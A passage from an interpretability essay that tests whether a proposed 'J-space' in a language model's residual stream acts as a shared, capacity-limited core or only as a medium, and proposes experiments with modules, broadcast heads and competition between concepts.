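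For test 3, one could calculate a participation coefficient for each direction from how strongly each module reads from and writes to it. This requires modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly separate modules. Wang's communities of heads could serve as the modules in GPT-2 small, if a model that small has a J-space.

Test 4 carries over best, because researchers can replace the content of a direction as easily as that of a unit.

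### Core or medium

The residual stream as a whole is a medium rather than a hub. It corresponds to the airspace on the airline map, which every flight passes through. Every component has access to the stream even before training, and deleting it would stop the model from working. Neither fact is evidence of how a trained model organises exchanges between its components.

A core should be more selective. Much of the model's processing should bypass it, and its contents should compete for limited capacity. The J-space meets the first condition well, since most of the variance lies outside it and the model can continue a Spanish passage without relying on it.

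It is less clear that the J-space is one shared channel. If the vectors for "France" and "spider" each had their own components to write and read them, "J-space" would just be a collective name for thousands of separate channels. The broadcast heads are evidence against this, because each relays many different J-lens vectors.

Competition between concepts would be further evidence, because private lines wouldn't have to share capacity. In the list experiment, new words push out old ones, but this may not be competition, because the task didn't require the model to remember the old words and attention can look back at earlier tokens. A better experiment would ask questions that require several unrelated concepts at the same position, then increase the number of concepts. If the concepts share a limited channel, adding one should weaken the others even though the model still needs them all.
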